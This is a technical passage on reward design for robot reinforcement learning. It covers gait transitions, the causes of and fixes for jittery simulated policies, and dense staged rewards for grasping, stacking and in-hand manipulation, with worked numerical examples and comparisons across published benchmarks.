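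A robot lets researchers vary the reward and see which term matters. Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, argue that the main reason to change gait is viability, or avoiding falls. On flat ground, changing from a walk to a trot both reduced a simulated A1's cost of transport and made it harder to push over, so the test could not show whether energy or viability explained the change. They then trained the robot to cross a row of gaps 14 to 20 cm wide, with 14 cm of ground between them. It changed from a trot to a pronk, and its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

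This shows that terrain can make a gait worthwhile even if it uses more energy. It is much less informative about a horse on a level treadmill, where there are no obstacles to jump.

Shafiee and colleagues also trained 64 policies with different weights on viability, cost of transport and peak force. The best one, with a high weight on viability and low weights on the other two, succeeded in 99.25% of 2,400 gap crossings. Medium or high energy weights sharply reduced the success rate, even when the viability weight was high. With a low viability weight, all 12 policies that had any energy penalty stood still for the whole episode.

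## Why do policies trained in simulation shake, and what smooths them?

A policy jitters when its commands jump back and forth much faster than the task requires. The rapid foot tapping that Fu and colleagues stopped with an energy penalty is one example. Jitter can overheat motors and make a robot fall. The reward, the simulated motors and the sensors can all contribute to it.

### Where jitter comes from

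Task reward terms don't penalize rapid switching in motor torque. When torque alternates quickly, the opposing pushes nearly cancel, and doubling the frequency cuts the limb's movement to a quarter. The body's speed hardly changes, so a velocity-tracking term gives a shaking robot almost the same reward as a smooth one.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this kind of shaking without a robot. An agent observes its distance s from a goal and chooses an action a, which is the distance it moves. The best policy is a = s, which reaches the goal in one step. The trained agents learned something closer to a switch, with a large action in either direction. Suppose the switch gives +1 or −1 and the goal is 0.3 ahead. The agent overshoots by 0.7, steps back to 0.3 short of the goal, and repeats the cycle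 forever. Mysore and colleagues suspected that agents learn to oscillate early in training and then fail to escape the behavior.

Applying full torque towards the target and then full torque to brake can also be the fastest way to move a limb. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, attribute it to idealised simulated motors, which can deliver any torque in any state. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, similarly point to missing torque limits and motors that respond instantly. With a PD stiffness of 50 Nm/rad, a target that flips between 0.3 rad above and below the joint's angle changes the torque by 30 Nm at every step. A simulated motor can follow that, but a real one may still be responding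 to the previous command.

Delay can make even a good policy oscillate. Suppose each action in the toy problem takes effect one step late. Starting from an error of 1, the policy a = s, which is ideal without delay, produces errors of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, and so on without end. A policy that corrects only a quarter of the error at each step settles without overshooting. It performs worse than a = s when there is no delay, so training in a simulator with instant motors favours the policy that will oscillate on the real robot.

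Exploration noise has a less direct effect. Engineers normally switch it off at deployment, so it doesn't reach the motors, but during training it can hide a small tremor in the underlying commands. Exploration noise doesn't always make policies rougher. On a simulated lunar lander, Mysore and colleagues measured roughness scores of 35 and 38 for two algorithms that add noise to a deterministic policy, and 8 and 11 for two that learn a stochastic policy, one of them PPO. They suspected that the stochastic policies explored better.

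### The motor model on ANYmal

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, tested how much the simulated motor matters. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which makes their response hard to predict. The team trained the same kind of walking policy with three motor models:

- an ideal motor with no delay, which delivers any commanded torque at once
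- an analytical model that ran the motor's real control code, with friction, damping and delays tuned by hand for more than a week
- a small neural network, the actuator network, trained on measurements from the real motors

With the policies trained on the first two models, the real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing one step. Hwangbo and colleagues thought unmodelled delays were probably the cause. With the policy trained on the actuator network, the robot walked, and in one test the policy worked for five minutes without a failure.

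The actuator network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's current position error and velocity, and their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The team collected over a million training samples from the 12 joints by moving the robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 Hz for less than four minutes. The wide range was essential because networks trained on a narrower one produced unnatural oscillation even in simulation. On data from the walking policies, the network's average error was 0.97 Nm, compared with 5.74 Nm for the ideal motor model.

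All three policies had the same training procedure, including a penalty on abrupt changes in torque. The penalty evidently could not make up for a wrong motor model. But this result applies most strongly to motors like ANYmal's, since Hwangbo and colleagues cite a small robot, Minitaur, whose simpler direct-drive motors engineers had modelled accurately by hand.

A more recent alternative to measuring the motors is to disturb the simulated ones at random. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained policies for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid whose 100:1 gears make its motors hard to model. Randomly generated neural networks disturbed the joint torques by up to 50 Nm in half of the simulated robots. Policies trained this way and policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation both walked on the real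 robot. The two methods differed on a soft gym mat with extra weight on the robot, where all the policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell. Both methods included random delays of up to 10 milliseconds, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would work without them.

### Penalising changes in the action

The most common remedy for jitter is the action-rate penalty, already familiar from the walking rewards. Some designers add a second-difference penalty, which measures how much the change itself varies from one step to the next:

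- action rate: ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²
- second difference: ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖²

An output that rises at a constant rate incurs the penalty on changes in output between steps but not the penalty on changes in that rate, which applies to reversals and sudden starts. *SLR* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses both penalties, each with a weight of −0.01, on a quadruped with 12 joints.

Suppose every output flips between +1 and −1 at each step. Each output changes by 2, so the action-rate penalty is 0.01 × 12 × 2² = 0.48 per step. Now suppose each output swings smoothly at 1.5 Hz, about the rhythm of a walking leg, with an amplitude of 0.3. For a swing of amplitude A and frequency f at a control rate F, the mean squared change per step is

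2A² sin²(πf/F)

At 50 Hz this is 0.0016 per joint, which makes the penalty about 0.0002 for all twelve.

| What the 12 outputs do | Action-rate penalty per step | Second-difference penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| Flip between +1 and −1 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| Flip between +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.043 | 0.17 |
| Swing at 1.5 Hz, amplitude 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.000007 |

Perfect tracking adds 1.5 to this reward, so the two penalties together outweigh the tracking reward for the largest flips but barely affect walking. At equal amplitude, the first penalty is about 225 times as large for flipping as for the swing, and the second is about 25,000 times as large. Penalising the third derivative of the action may help further. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared penalties on successive derivatives in four simulated control tasks, and the third-derivative penalty gave the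 smoothest control.

During training, however, the penalty mostly measures exploration noise. If the noise on each output has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared difference between two successive outputs is 0.5 even when the intended action stays the same. For 12 joints, the resulting penalty is 0.06 per step, about 300 times the penalty for the walking swing. The policy can greatly reduce its penalty by exploring less, which is a drawback if it has not yet learned to walk.

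### The weight depends on the control rate

An action-rate weight copied from a 50 Hz policy to a 200 Hz one penalizes the same motion much less, because the action changes less between steps. The table gives the penalty per step for 12 joints at an amplitude of 0.3 and a weight of 0.01.

| Control rate | 1.5 Hz swing | 20 Hz tremor | Flip at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 0.00019 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
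| 100 Hz | 0.00005 | 0.0075 | 0.043 |
| 200 Hz | 0.00001 | 0.0021 | 0.043 |

A penalty on the squared change in action between control steps weakens as the control rate rises. For a 20 Hz tremor, the average penalty per step is about a tenth as large at 200 Hz as at 50 Hz. If the code multiplies reward weights by the length of a control step, as Rudin and colleagues do, the weight must rise fourfold each time the control rate doubles to keep the penalty on slow motion the same. If the code doesn't, the weight must only double, because the penalty is applied twice as often. Penalizing the change per second instead of per step avoids most of the problem.

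This may partly explain why fast controllers shake more, but it can't be the whole reason. Mysore and colleagues found that networks acting much faster than the system can respond were more prone to jitter, even in tasks with no smoothness penalty.

Weights can also differ between joints. Before squaring each joint's change, Cha and colleagues divide it by 0.9 for the hip's turning joint, 0.55 for the knee and 0.45 for the ankle. The same change is therefore penalized four times as much at the ankle as at the hip's turning joint.

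### When the penalty is too strong

Moving a joint target by a distance D in n equal steps gives a total action-rate penalty proportional to D²/n. Spreading the move over ten steps instead of one cuts the penalty to a tenth, but at 50 Hz it takes 0.2 seconds. A robot that has just been pushed may not have that long to place its foot. Ending the episode early in a fall usually loses far more reward than one abrupt step, so a well-trained policy can still learn to react quickly. If the penalty weight is large enough, the policy will react late to smaller disturbances and to changes in the command.

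A penalty that is too strong can also leave the robot standing still, as a large weight on the energy penalty did. To avoid this, Hwangbo and colleagues started their penalties low and raised them during training.

### Filtering the output

A low-pass filter, which averages recent policy outputs before they reach the motors, adds a lag. It seems a simpler solution, but a policy trained without the filter was not trained to handle that lag. In the toy problem, suppose the filter outputs the mean of the new action and its own previous output. Starting from an error of 1, the ideal policy now leaves errors of 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, and so on, so it overshoots before settling.

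When Mysore and colleagues added moving-average and median filters to a trained network, they saw minor overshoot and oscillation, and with a third type of filter, a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place can also fail, because the next state then depends on past outputs that the policy doesn't observe. Giving the policy those outputs worked on simple tasks but not on the researchers' drone.

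Training with a filter has worked on walking robots, but Chen, He and colleagues got lower tracking rewards with a filter than with smoothness penalties, and suggested that the filter reduces exploration. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports that filters also considerably weaken a character's response to pushes.

### Smoothing the network directly

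A reward term tells the learning algorithm only that a sampled action scored badly. Mysore and colleagues instead added a loss to the network's own training objective, so that the algorithm can compute exactly how to change the network to make its output smoother. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

Here J is the usual objective, π(s) is the policy's action in state s without exploration noise, and s̄ₜ is a copy of the state with small random changes. The temporal loss, weighted by λ_T, penalizes differences between successive actions, and the spatial loss, weighted by λ_S, penalizes differences between actions in nearly identical states.

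The spatial loss matters because of sensor noise. ANYmal cannot measure joint velocity directly, so its software calculates it from successive positions, and Hwangbo and colleagues added errors of up to 0.5 rad/s in training to imitate the resulting noise. If an output changes by 0.1 for every rad/s of measured velocity, that noise moves it by about 0.04 per step, as much as the 1.5 Hz walking swing does. This movement doesn't occur in a noise-free simulator, so a temporal loss computed there would not penalize it. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that temporal smoothness is enough when the policy observes the true state, but that noisy observations also call for spatial smoothness.

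Mysore and colleagues tested both losses on a real quadrotor, averaging results over ten trained policies for each version. They compared these with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a heavily engineered reward, and with a conventional controller.

| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
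| Temporal loss only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial loss only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight but tracked commands less accurately. With the temporal loss alone, roughness was about 20 times higher in flight than in simulation, which fits the argument about sensor noise. The spatial loss alone gave smoother control in flight than the temporal loss alone, but tracked commands far worse. This result doesn't support the claim in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the CAPS experiments show the temporal loss matters more for smoothness.

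Strong smoothing can also make manipulation fail more often. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) applied CAPS to a robot arm's policy, and the strong setting lowered jerk but cut the success rate to 73.3%.

### Limiting the network's sensitivity

Chen, He and colleagues noticed that policies trained with smoothness rewards had smaller gradients, meaning that their outputs changed less when their inputs changed. They decided to penalise the gradient itself. Their Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) maximise

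J − λ E[‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²]

where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The method started as a strict limit of this kind on every state, but computing the worst case is intractable. Chen, He and colleagues replaced it with an average over sampled states and a fixed weight λ, so in practice LCP is a penalty and guarantees no limit.

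For a policy that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected LCP penalty is the squared sensitivity of the mean action divided by σ². Reducing the noise therefore raises the LCP penalty but lowers the action-rate penalty. LCP should discourage a policy from giving up exploration too soon, though Chen, He and colleagues did not test this.

Each version was trained three times and tested in 1,000 simulated environments for ten seconds. Jitter here is the third derivative of the action or joint position.

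| Method | Action jitter | Joint jitter | Energy | Tracking return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 0.41 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 0.23 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 0.19 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 0.17 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| LCP, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

Every kind of smoothing lowered the tracking return, which is why training doesn't find smooth motion on its own. LCP reduced action jitter by 44% compared with smoothness rewards, but the joints moved about equally smoothly under both methods. The difference in return between the two is well within the variation between runs. At λ = 0.01, the joints moved at about a quarter of their usual speed and the robot became sluggish.

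The stronger argument for LCP is convenience. One weight, λ, replaces several, and the same λ and reward worked on four real humanoids (the Fourier GR1T1 and GR1T2, the Unitree H1 and the much smaller Berkeley Humanoid). The real-world tests covered only walking and included no policy trained with smoothness rewards, so they don't show which method transfers better.

The penalty also has to cover everything the policy observes. When Chen, He and colleagues penalised sensitivity to the current observation alone, action jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16, because their policies also received past observations, and changes in those could still make the output jump.

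### What recent humanoid controllers use

The action-rate penalty remains the standard choice. It is the only explicit smoothness term that Seo and colleagues kept in their short reward, and *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* describes it as the prevailing approach for legged robots. According to the same paper, methods such as CAPS and LCP need less tuning but train slowly, which restricts them to simple tasks like walking.

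That restriction already looks doubtful. *Athena-WBC* removed the smoothness penalties from a humanoid's motion-copying reward and tried losses on the network instead. The action rate was 0.54 with the original reward and 0.85 with CAPS, one of these losses, so CAPS restored only part of the smoothness. Another network loss reached 0.56 and copied the motions more accurately than the original reward did. This suggests that moving smoothness out of the reward can improve tracking if the loss is well chosen.

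Cha and colleagues combine an action-rate penalty with the LCP gradient penalty on TOCABI, which runs its policy at 125 Hz. A 2024 comparison, *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, found that hybrids of existing smoothing methods outperformed the methods they were built from. *DAMP* (2026) adds the gradient penalty to a humanoid policy that learns from recorded motion, and *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) treats smoothness as a constraint.

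Newer methods try to smooth the policy without making it sluggish. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that a quadruped trained with a revised network loss walked more smoothly and efficiently and coped with sudden changes in commanded speed. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work limited sensitivity equally in all directions, mainly to stop oscillation. It uses the limits to set how readily a humanoid yields to contact in each task.

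## How are dense rewards built for grasping and dexterous hands?

Designers of manipulation rewards add terms for the steps that come before success: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it and placing it. Without these terms, a robot arm learning to lift a cube gets no feedback at first, because a reward for the cube's height stays at zero until the gripper closes on the cube. A walking robot gets feedback from a speed term almost from the start, because its speed changes with every step.

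### Distance terms

The cube-lifting task in robosuite, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, is a standard example. At each step the robot earns

- up to 1 for bringing the gripper close to the cube
- a further 0.25 while it grasps the cube
- a further 1 once it has lifted the cube, for a total of 2.25

*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) gives the distance term as 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube. The term is 1 at the cube and falls towards 0 with distance. Other tasks use curves that fall more gradually.

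| Distance | 1 − tanh(10d) | 1 − tanh(5d) | exp(−5d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| 10 cm | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 2 cm | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the width involves the same trade-off as for the speed kernel. Unlike that kernel, these curves are steepest at the target, so with 1 − tanh(10d), closing the last centimetre adds 0.1 to the reward. That helps with grasping, because a gripper that stops a centimetre short may miss the object.

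### Why waiting can be worth more than finishing

Suppose a designer keeps the reaching and grasping terms but gives the 2.25 only once, and ends the episode when the cube leaves the table. A robot that has learned to grasp can then hold the cube on the table and earn 1.25 at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth

1.25 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 125

Lifting the cube earns a reward of 2.25 and nothing afterwards, so the best policy never lifts it. A larger final reward would work only if it exceeded 125. This threshold rises with the discount factor, from 25 at 0.95 to 1,250 at 0.999, so a bonus that works in one training run can fail in another with a higher discount factor.

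The simplest fix is to keep giving the reward after success. Robosuite gives the 2.25 reward at every step while the cube is lifted, and every episode runs for a fixed number of steps (1,000 by default). Lifting is then worth 225, while holding is still worth 125.

The average reward may not reveal that a robot never completes its task. In an engineer's 2026 log published by Classmethod, a G1 humanoid learning to lift a bottle reached an average reward of about +0.91 with a lift success rate of zero. The robot failed because its arm followed a fixed script, not because it hovered. With the script, the hand often met the bottle in the wrong place and pushed it over.

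### Stages in rising order

ManiSkill, another collection of simulated tasks, has a task in which the robot carries a cube to a goal position. The reward in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* is

r = [1 − tanh(5d)] + G + G × [1 − tanh(5g)] + P × [1 − tanh(5‖q̇‖)]

Here d is the distance from gripper to cube, g is the distance from cube to goal, and ‖q̇‖ measures how fast the joints are moving. G is 1 while the robot grasps the cube, and P is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal; each is 0 otherwise. When the cube is at the goal and the robot is still, the code replaces the sum with 5.

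Because the goal term is multiplied by G, the robot earns nothing extra by pushing the cube along the table. The reward of 5 for success is also a clear step up, since the sum can't exceed about 3.2 while any joint moves faster than 0.2 rad/s. But success is only sure to pay more than near-success if the robot keeps earning the 5. If the training code ended the episode at success, two steps of near-success would earn more than a single reward of 5.

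In the stacking task, the robot must place a red cube on a green one and let go. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* gives each stage its own reward range instead of adding terms together.

| What the robot has achieved | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper approaches the red cube | 0 to 2 |
| Gripper holds the red cube | 4 to 5, rising as the cube nears its place |
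| Red cube is on the green cube | 6 to 7, rising as the gripper opens and the cube settles |
| Robot has let go and the cube is still | 8 |

The lowest reward in each stage is higher than the highest reward in the stage before, so a robot that can reliably reach the next stage gains nothing by staying where it is. If its attempts often fail, staying can still be the better choice.

### Stacking bricks

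Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into several of these problems with a simulated Jaco arm. The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They trained ten agents with each of four rewards, adding one component at a time:

| Reward components | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacking | nothing |
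| plus 0.25 for grasping | to grasp, very slowly |
| plus 0.125 for getting close to the brick | to grasp quickly, but nothing further |
| plus smooth terms for the distance to the brick and to the stacking site | the full task |

The full version needed just under 10 million control steps, which would take 16 real robots less than ten hours. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. This is good evidence that a long task needs rewards between its stages as well as at the end of each. The evidence comes from simulation, though, where the exact positions of the bricks are known.

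Popov and colleagues arrived at that reward after several failures. In one, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it. They had treated a height of 3 cm above the table as proof of a grasp, but calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so flipping it was enough to earn the reward. In another, the arm learned a grip that worked for lifting but was unsuitable for stacking. The grasping reward was the same for either grip, and an arm that never stacks gets no information about which is better.

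The third failure was a version of hovering, in which the arm held the brick instead of stacking it because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With 0.25 per step for holding and 1 for stacking, and no reward after a failed attempt, letting go is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The smooth distance term raises the reward for holding the brick at the stacking site to 0.5, so letting go must then succeed more than half the time. ManiSkill's stacking reward avoids most of this problem, because once the red cube is on the green one, the reward no longer depends on holding it and rises as the fingers open.

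### Rewarding movement instead of position

Hovering is possible because the robot earns reward for where it is. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, instead reward getting closer than before. Their simulated robot is a Kuka arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand, which must pick up objects and then hold, throw or turn them. The reaching term is

r_reach = α × max(d_closest − d, 0)

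where d is the current distance from hand to object and d_closest is the smallest distance so far in the attempt. A hand that starts 0.5 m away can earn at most 0.5α from this term, however long it takes and however often it backs off. Moving away and coming back earns nothing, so the robot can't profit from going to and fro as the agent in the earlier toy problem did. Backing off also has no penalty, unlike with a potential-based term, so the hand can retreat from a bad grasp and try again.

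Once the object is 15 cm above the table, the robot gets a one-time bonus, the lifting term switches off, and a similar best-so-far term for the distance to the target switches on. Petrenko and colleagues use the two terms separately because a robot rewarded for both at once might slide the object to the edge of the table nearest the target and leave it there, since lifting it would risk dropping it.

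The lifting term is an exception to their principle. As printed, it rewards the object's height at every step, so a robot could keep collecting reward by holding the object at 14 cm. The bonus and the later terms have to outweigh that reward.

A best-so-far reward also depends on the past, so the same pose can lead to different future rewards depending on how close the hand came to the object earlier. Petrenko and colleagues therefore include in the policy's observations the closest distances so far and a flag for whether the robot has picked up the object. Policies trained with a gait clock need to observe its phase for the same reason.

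### Hands with several fingers

A hand has many parts, so the designer must choose which distances the reward uses. *COWBOY* (2026) and *ADEPT* (2026) use the distance from the object to the furthest tracked part of the hand, so touching the object with one fingertip doesn't earn the full reward. *DexRepNet++* (2026) adds up the fingertips' distances to the object's surface, D, in metres, and gives a reward of 0.1 × (1/(10D + 0.25) − 1). This is 0.3 when every fingertip touches the object, zero when the distances total 7.5 cm, and never below −0.1, so a distant hand receives only a mild penalty.

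Both *COWBOY* and *ADEPT* turn on the goal term only when the robot has some kind of hold on the object. *COWBOY* requires the object to be off the table with the palm and all fingertips within 15 cm of it, which should exclude most objects that the hand has knocked into the air. The goal term has a weight of 4, compared with 1 for the term that rewards the hand for being near the object. *ADEPT* requires the thumb and at least one other finger to each press on the object with more than 1 newton of force.

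When the object's orientation matters as well as its position, the designer normally has to choose how many degrees of rotation error count as much as a centimetre of position error. The three systems here that train arms with hands, *DexPBT*, *ADEPT* and *COWBOY*, instead compare points attached to the object with the same points at the goal pose. In *ADEPT* the points are the eight corners of an imaginary cube with 30 cm sides. Turning the cube by 30° about a vertical axis through its centre moves every corner by 11 cm, so that rotation counts as much as an 11 cm shift. The designer still sets the balance between rotation and position by choosing the cube's size, but needs only one weight.

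### Turning an object in the hand

In-hand reorientation means turning an object to a target orientation with the fingers without dropping it. In 2018, OpenAI's Dactyl project trained a human-like hand in simulation and then used it to turn a real block. The reward at each step was the reduction in rotation error, plus 5 for reaching the goal and minus 20 for dropping the block. The error is at most π radians, so progress towards one goal could earn at most about 3.1, and the penalty for a drop cancelled the bonuses from four successes.

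Some later rewards reward closeness again. At the start of training, *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023) uses a reward of the form λ/(θ + ε), where θ is the rotation error, plus fixed amounts for success and for a drop. If success leads to a new goal, this can make the robot hover near the current goal again, because reaching it means losing the high reward for being close.

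Suppose λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and the goal tolerance is 0.2 rad. Holding the object at an error of 0.25 rad earns 2.9 per step. If each new goal is 90° away and takes 50 steps of steady turning, the robot averages 1.25 per step on the way. The success bonus must then exceed about 80 for reaching goals to earn more than holding the object just outside the tolerance.

The same team later switches to a simpler reward for changes in position and rotation, with no separate success or drop terms. It reports that the total is easier to interpret, and says that it would like to drop the closeness reward completely. *Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* (2024) gives a reward of this kind with its coefficients:

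r = min(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ, 0.1) − 8(‖xₜ − x₀‖ − ‖xₜ₋₁ − x₀‖) − ⅙ Σ(q − q̄₀)⁴

Here x is the object's position, x₀ its starting position, q the finger joint angles and q̄₀ their starting values. If the object drifts by 1 cm, the robot loses 0.08, as much as it gains from turning the object by 4.6°. A 10 cm fall cancels the reward for about 46° of rotation, so the formula needs no separate drop penalty. Because of the fourth power, small finger movements are barely penalized. The penalty per step is 0.001 for a joint 0.3 rad from its start and 0.17 at 1 rad.

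With the limit of 0.1 rad per step, the policy gains nothing by spinning the object faster, and the slower motion transfers better to a real hand. *AnyRotate* (2024), which rotates objects continuously about a chosen axis, sets a limit of 0.025 rad. It also rewards good contacts, penalises bad ones, and ends the episode if the object's axis tilts too far from the chosen one.

A position penalty can stop a robot hand from learning to turn an object. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), the position error dominated early in training, when the hand could not yet turn the object without letting it drift, so the hand learned to hold it still. The fix was to combine the position and orientation errors in one term, presumably so that the robot could no longer do well on position alone.

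Newer rewards put more emphasis on grip quality. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) scores how well the current contacts could resist pushes and twists from different directions. The score saturates with force, so squeezing harder doesn't help, and it is measured relative to the grip at the start of the episode, because some objects allow a better grip than others. The position term is broad and weak while the rotation error is large, so the fingers can shift the object as they change their hold, which is another way to avoid the hold-still problem. *PTLD* (2026) rewards fingertip contact and a centred object, and adds a bonus for reaching several goals in a row.

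Short rewards still work for simpler tasks. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) trains a tendon-driven hand to spin a cube about the vertical axis with

r = (ω − 100 × fall − ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²) × 0.05

where ω is the spin rate in radians per second and 0.05 is the length of a control step in seconds. The drop penalty of 100 looks severe, but after the multiplication it is 5, or five seconds of spinning at 1 rad/s. The fall also ends the episode. The action term has a physical reason, since the change in action is proportional to how much cable the motors must wind in one step.

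### Hands on walking robots

When a legged robot also manipulates, designers usually keep most of the walking reward terms and change the task terms. In *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control*, Schperberg, Wang and Di Cairano (2026) mount an arm on a Unitree Go2. A conventional controller moves the arm, and a learned policy moves the legs. Of the policy's 14 reward terms, two track the commanded velocity of the hand instead of the body. The other 12 are common in walking rewards and include air time, foot slip, torque and action rate. The air-time and slip terms switch off when the commanded hand speed is near zero.

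Walking and manipulation can also need conflicting reward terms. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (Girgin, Castelblanco and colleagues, 2026) trains a Go2 to touch objects with its front right foot. The manipulation reward penalises body velocity in every direction, while the walking reward penalises only vertical movement and rewards following a horizontal command. Girgin and colleagues avoid the conflict by training separate policies and switching between them when the robot arrives.

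One foot-position reward combines a broad curve, 1/(1 + d), with a steeper tanh curve that matters only near the target. It adds a bonus once the foot has stayed within a threshold distance for a minimum time, so passing through the target doesn't earn the bonus.

The two skills can also interfere during training, because an untrained arm swings and throws the body off balance. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) holds the arm fixed for the first 10,000 of 80,000 training iterations so that the legs learn to walk before the arm starts to move.

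### Two rewards for the same benchmark

Researchers also use dense rewards to compare learning algorithms, and the choice of reward can determine which one performs best. Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Its original rewards (V1) adapted a single pick-and-place reward to every task. Its developers later overwrote them with new ones (V2), and papers continued to compare V1 results with V2 results.

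The V1 reward guides the gripper through a fixed sequence of movements, and for pick-and-place it rises from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. The V2 rewards range from 0 to 10 in every task. Each scores a few conditions, such as "the gripper holds the object", between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with the Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab). When one condition is fully met, the result equals the other's score, and two conditions scored at 0.5 give 0.33.

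In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran several algorithms that train one policy on many tasks. The table shows success rates in percent on the ten-task set, with the published figures taken from the paper that introduced MOORE.

| Algorithm | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
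| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but the MOORE result used the V2 reward and the Soft Modularization result used V1. When both use the same reward, Soft Modularization is 10 points ahead on V1 and about level on V2. The choice of reward also changes PaCo's deficit from 45 points to 11. The results on all 50 tasks are less clear, partly because the paper gives two different V2 scores for MOORE, 65.3 and 72.0.

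The reward version also affected comparisons between algorithms that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. RL² performed far worse on V1 than on V2, while MAML did equally well on both. As a result, MAML appears better than RL² on V1, but there is no significant difference between them on V2. RL² receives the reward as an input to its network, and McLean and colleagues think V1's large unnormalised values caused its poor performance.

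*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already noted that the rewritten rewards changed its baseline results. Even within one task, the reward can matter more than the algorithm. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight rewards for Meta-World's button-pressing task, and the same algorithm, trained for a million steps on each, reached success rates from 0% to 89%.

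### Where sparse rewards and demonstrations do better

A sparse reward avoids all these problems, but it outperforms a dense one mainly when something else brings the robot close to success.

Changing where episodes start can reduce the need for a dense reward. Popov and colleagues' arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone when both bricks started on the table. They then started episodes at random points along the path of an already trained controller, some of them moments before success. With the same sparse reward, every agent learned the full task within 1 million steps, about a tenth of what the dense reward had needed. This comparison excludes the work of obtaining the controller, but a human demonstrator could supply the starting points instead. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) similarly started a real Sawyer arm with a block already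 in its gripper, and the arm learned to stack Lego blocks in under two hours.

Another way is to make success easier at first. *DexPBT* counts an object as placed if it is within 7.5 cm of the target, then tightens the limit by 10% each time the policy averages more than three successes in a row, until it reaches 1 cm after 20 reductions. *ADEPT* starts training without gravity and gradually adds it.

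Sparse rewards also have an advantage when the robot can't measure distances accurately, since an error in the object's estimated position changes a distance term at every step. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* trains with a dense reward first, to learn quickly, and then switches to a sparse one. *DrS* (2024) learns a dense reward for each stage of a task, using only signals that show which stage the robot has reached. The learned reward can be reused for new tasks in the same family.

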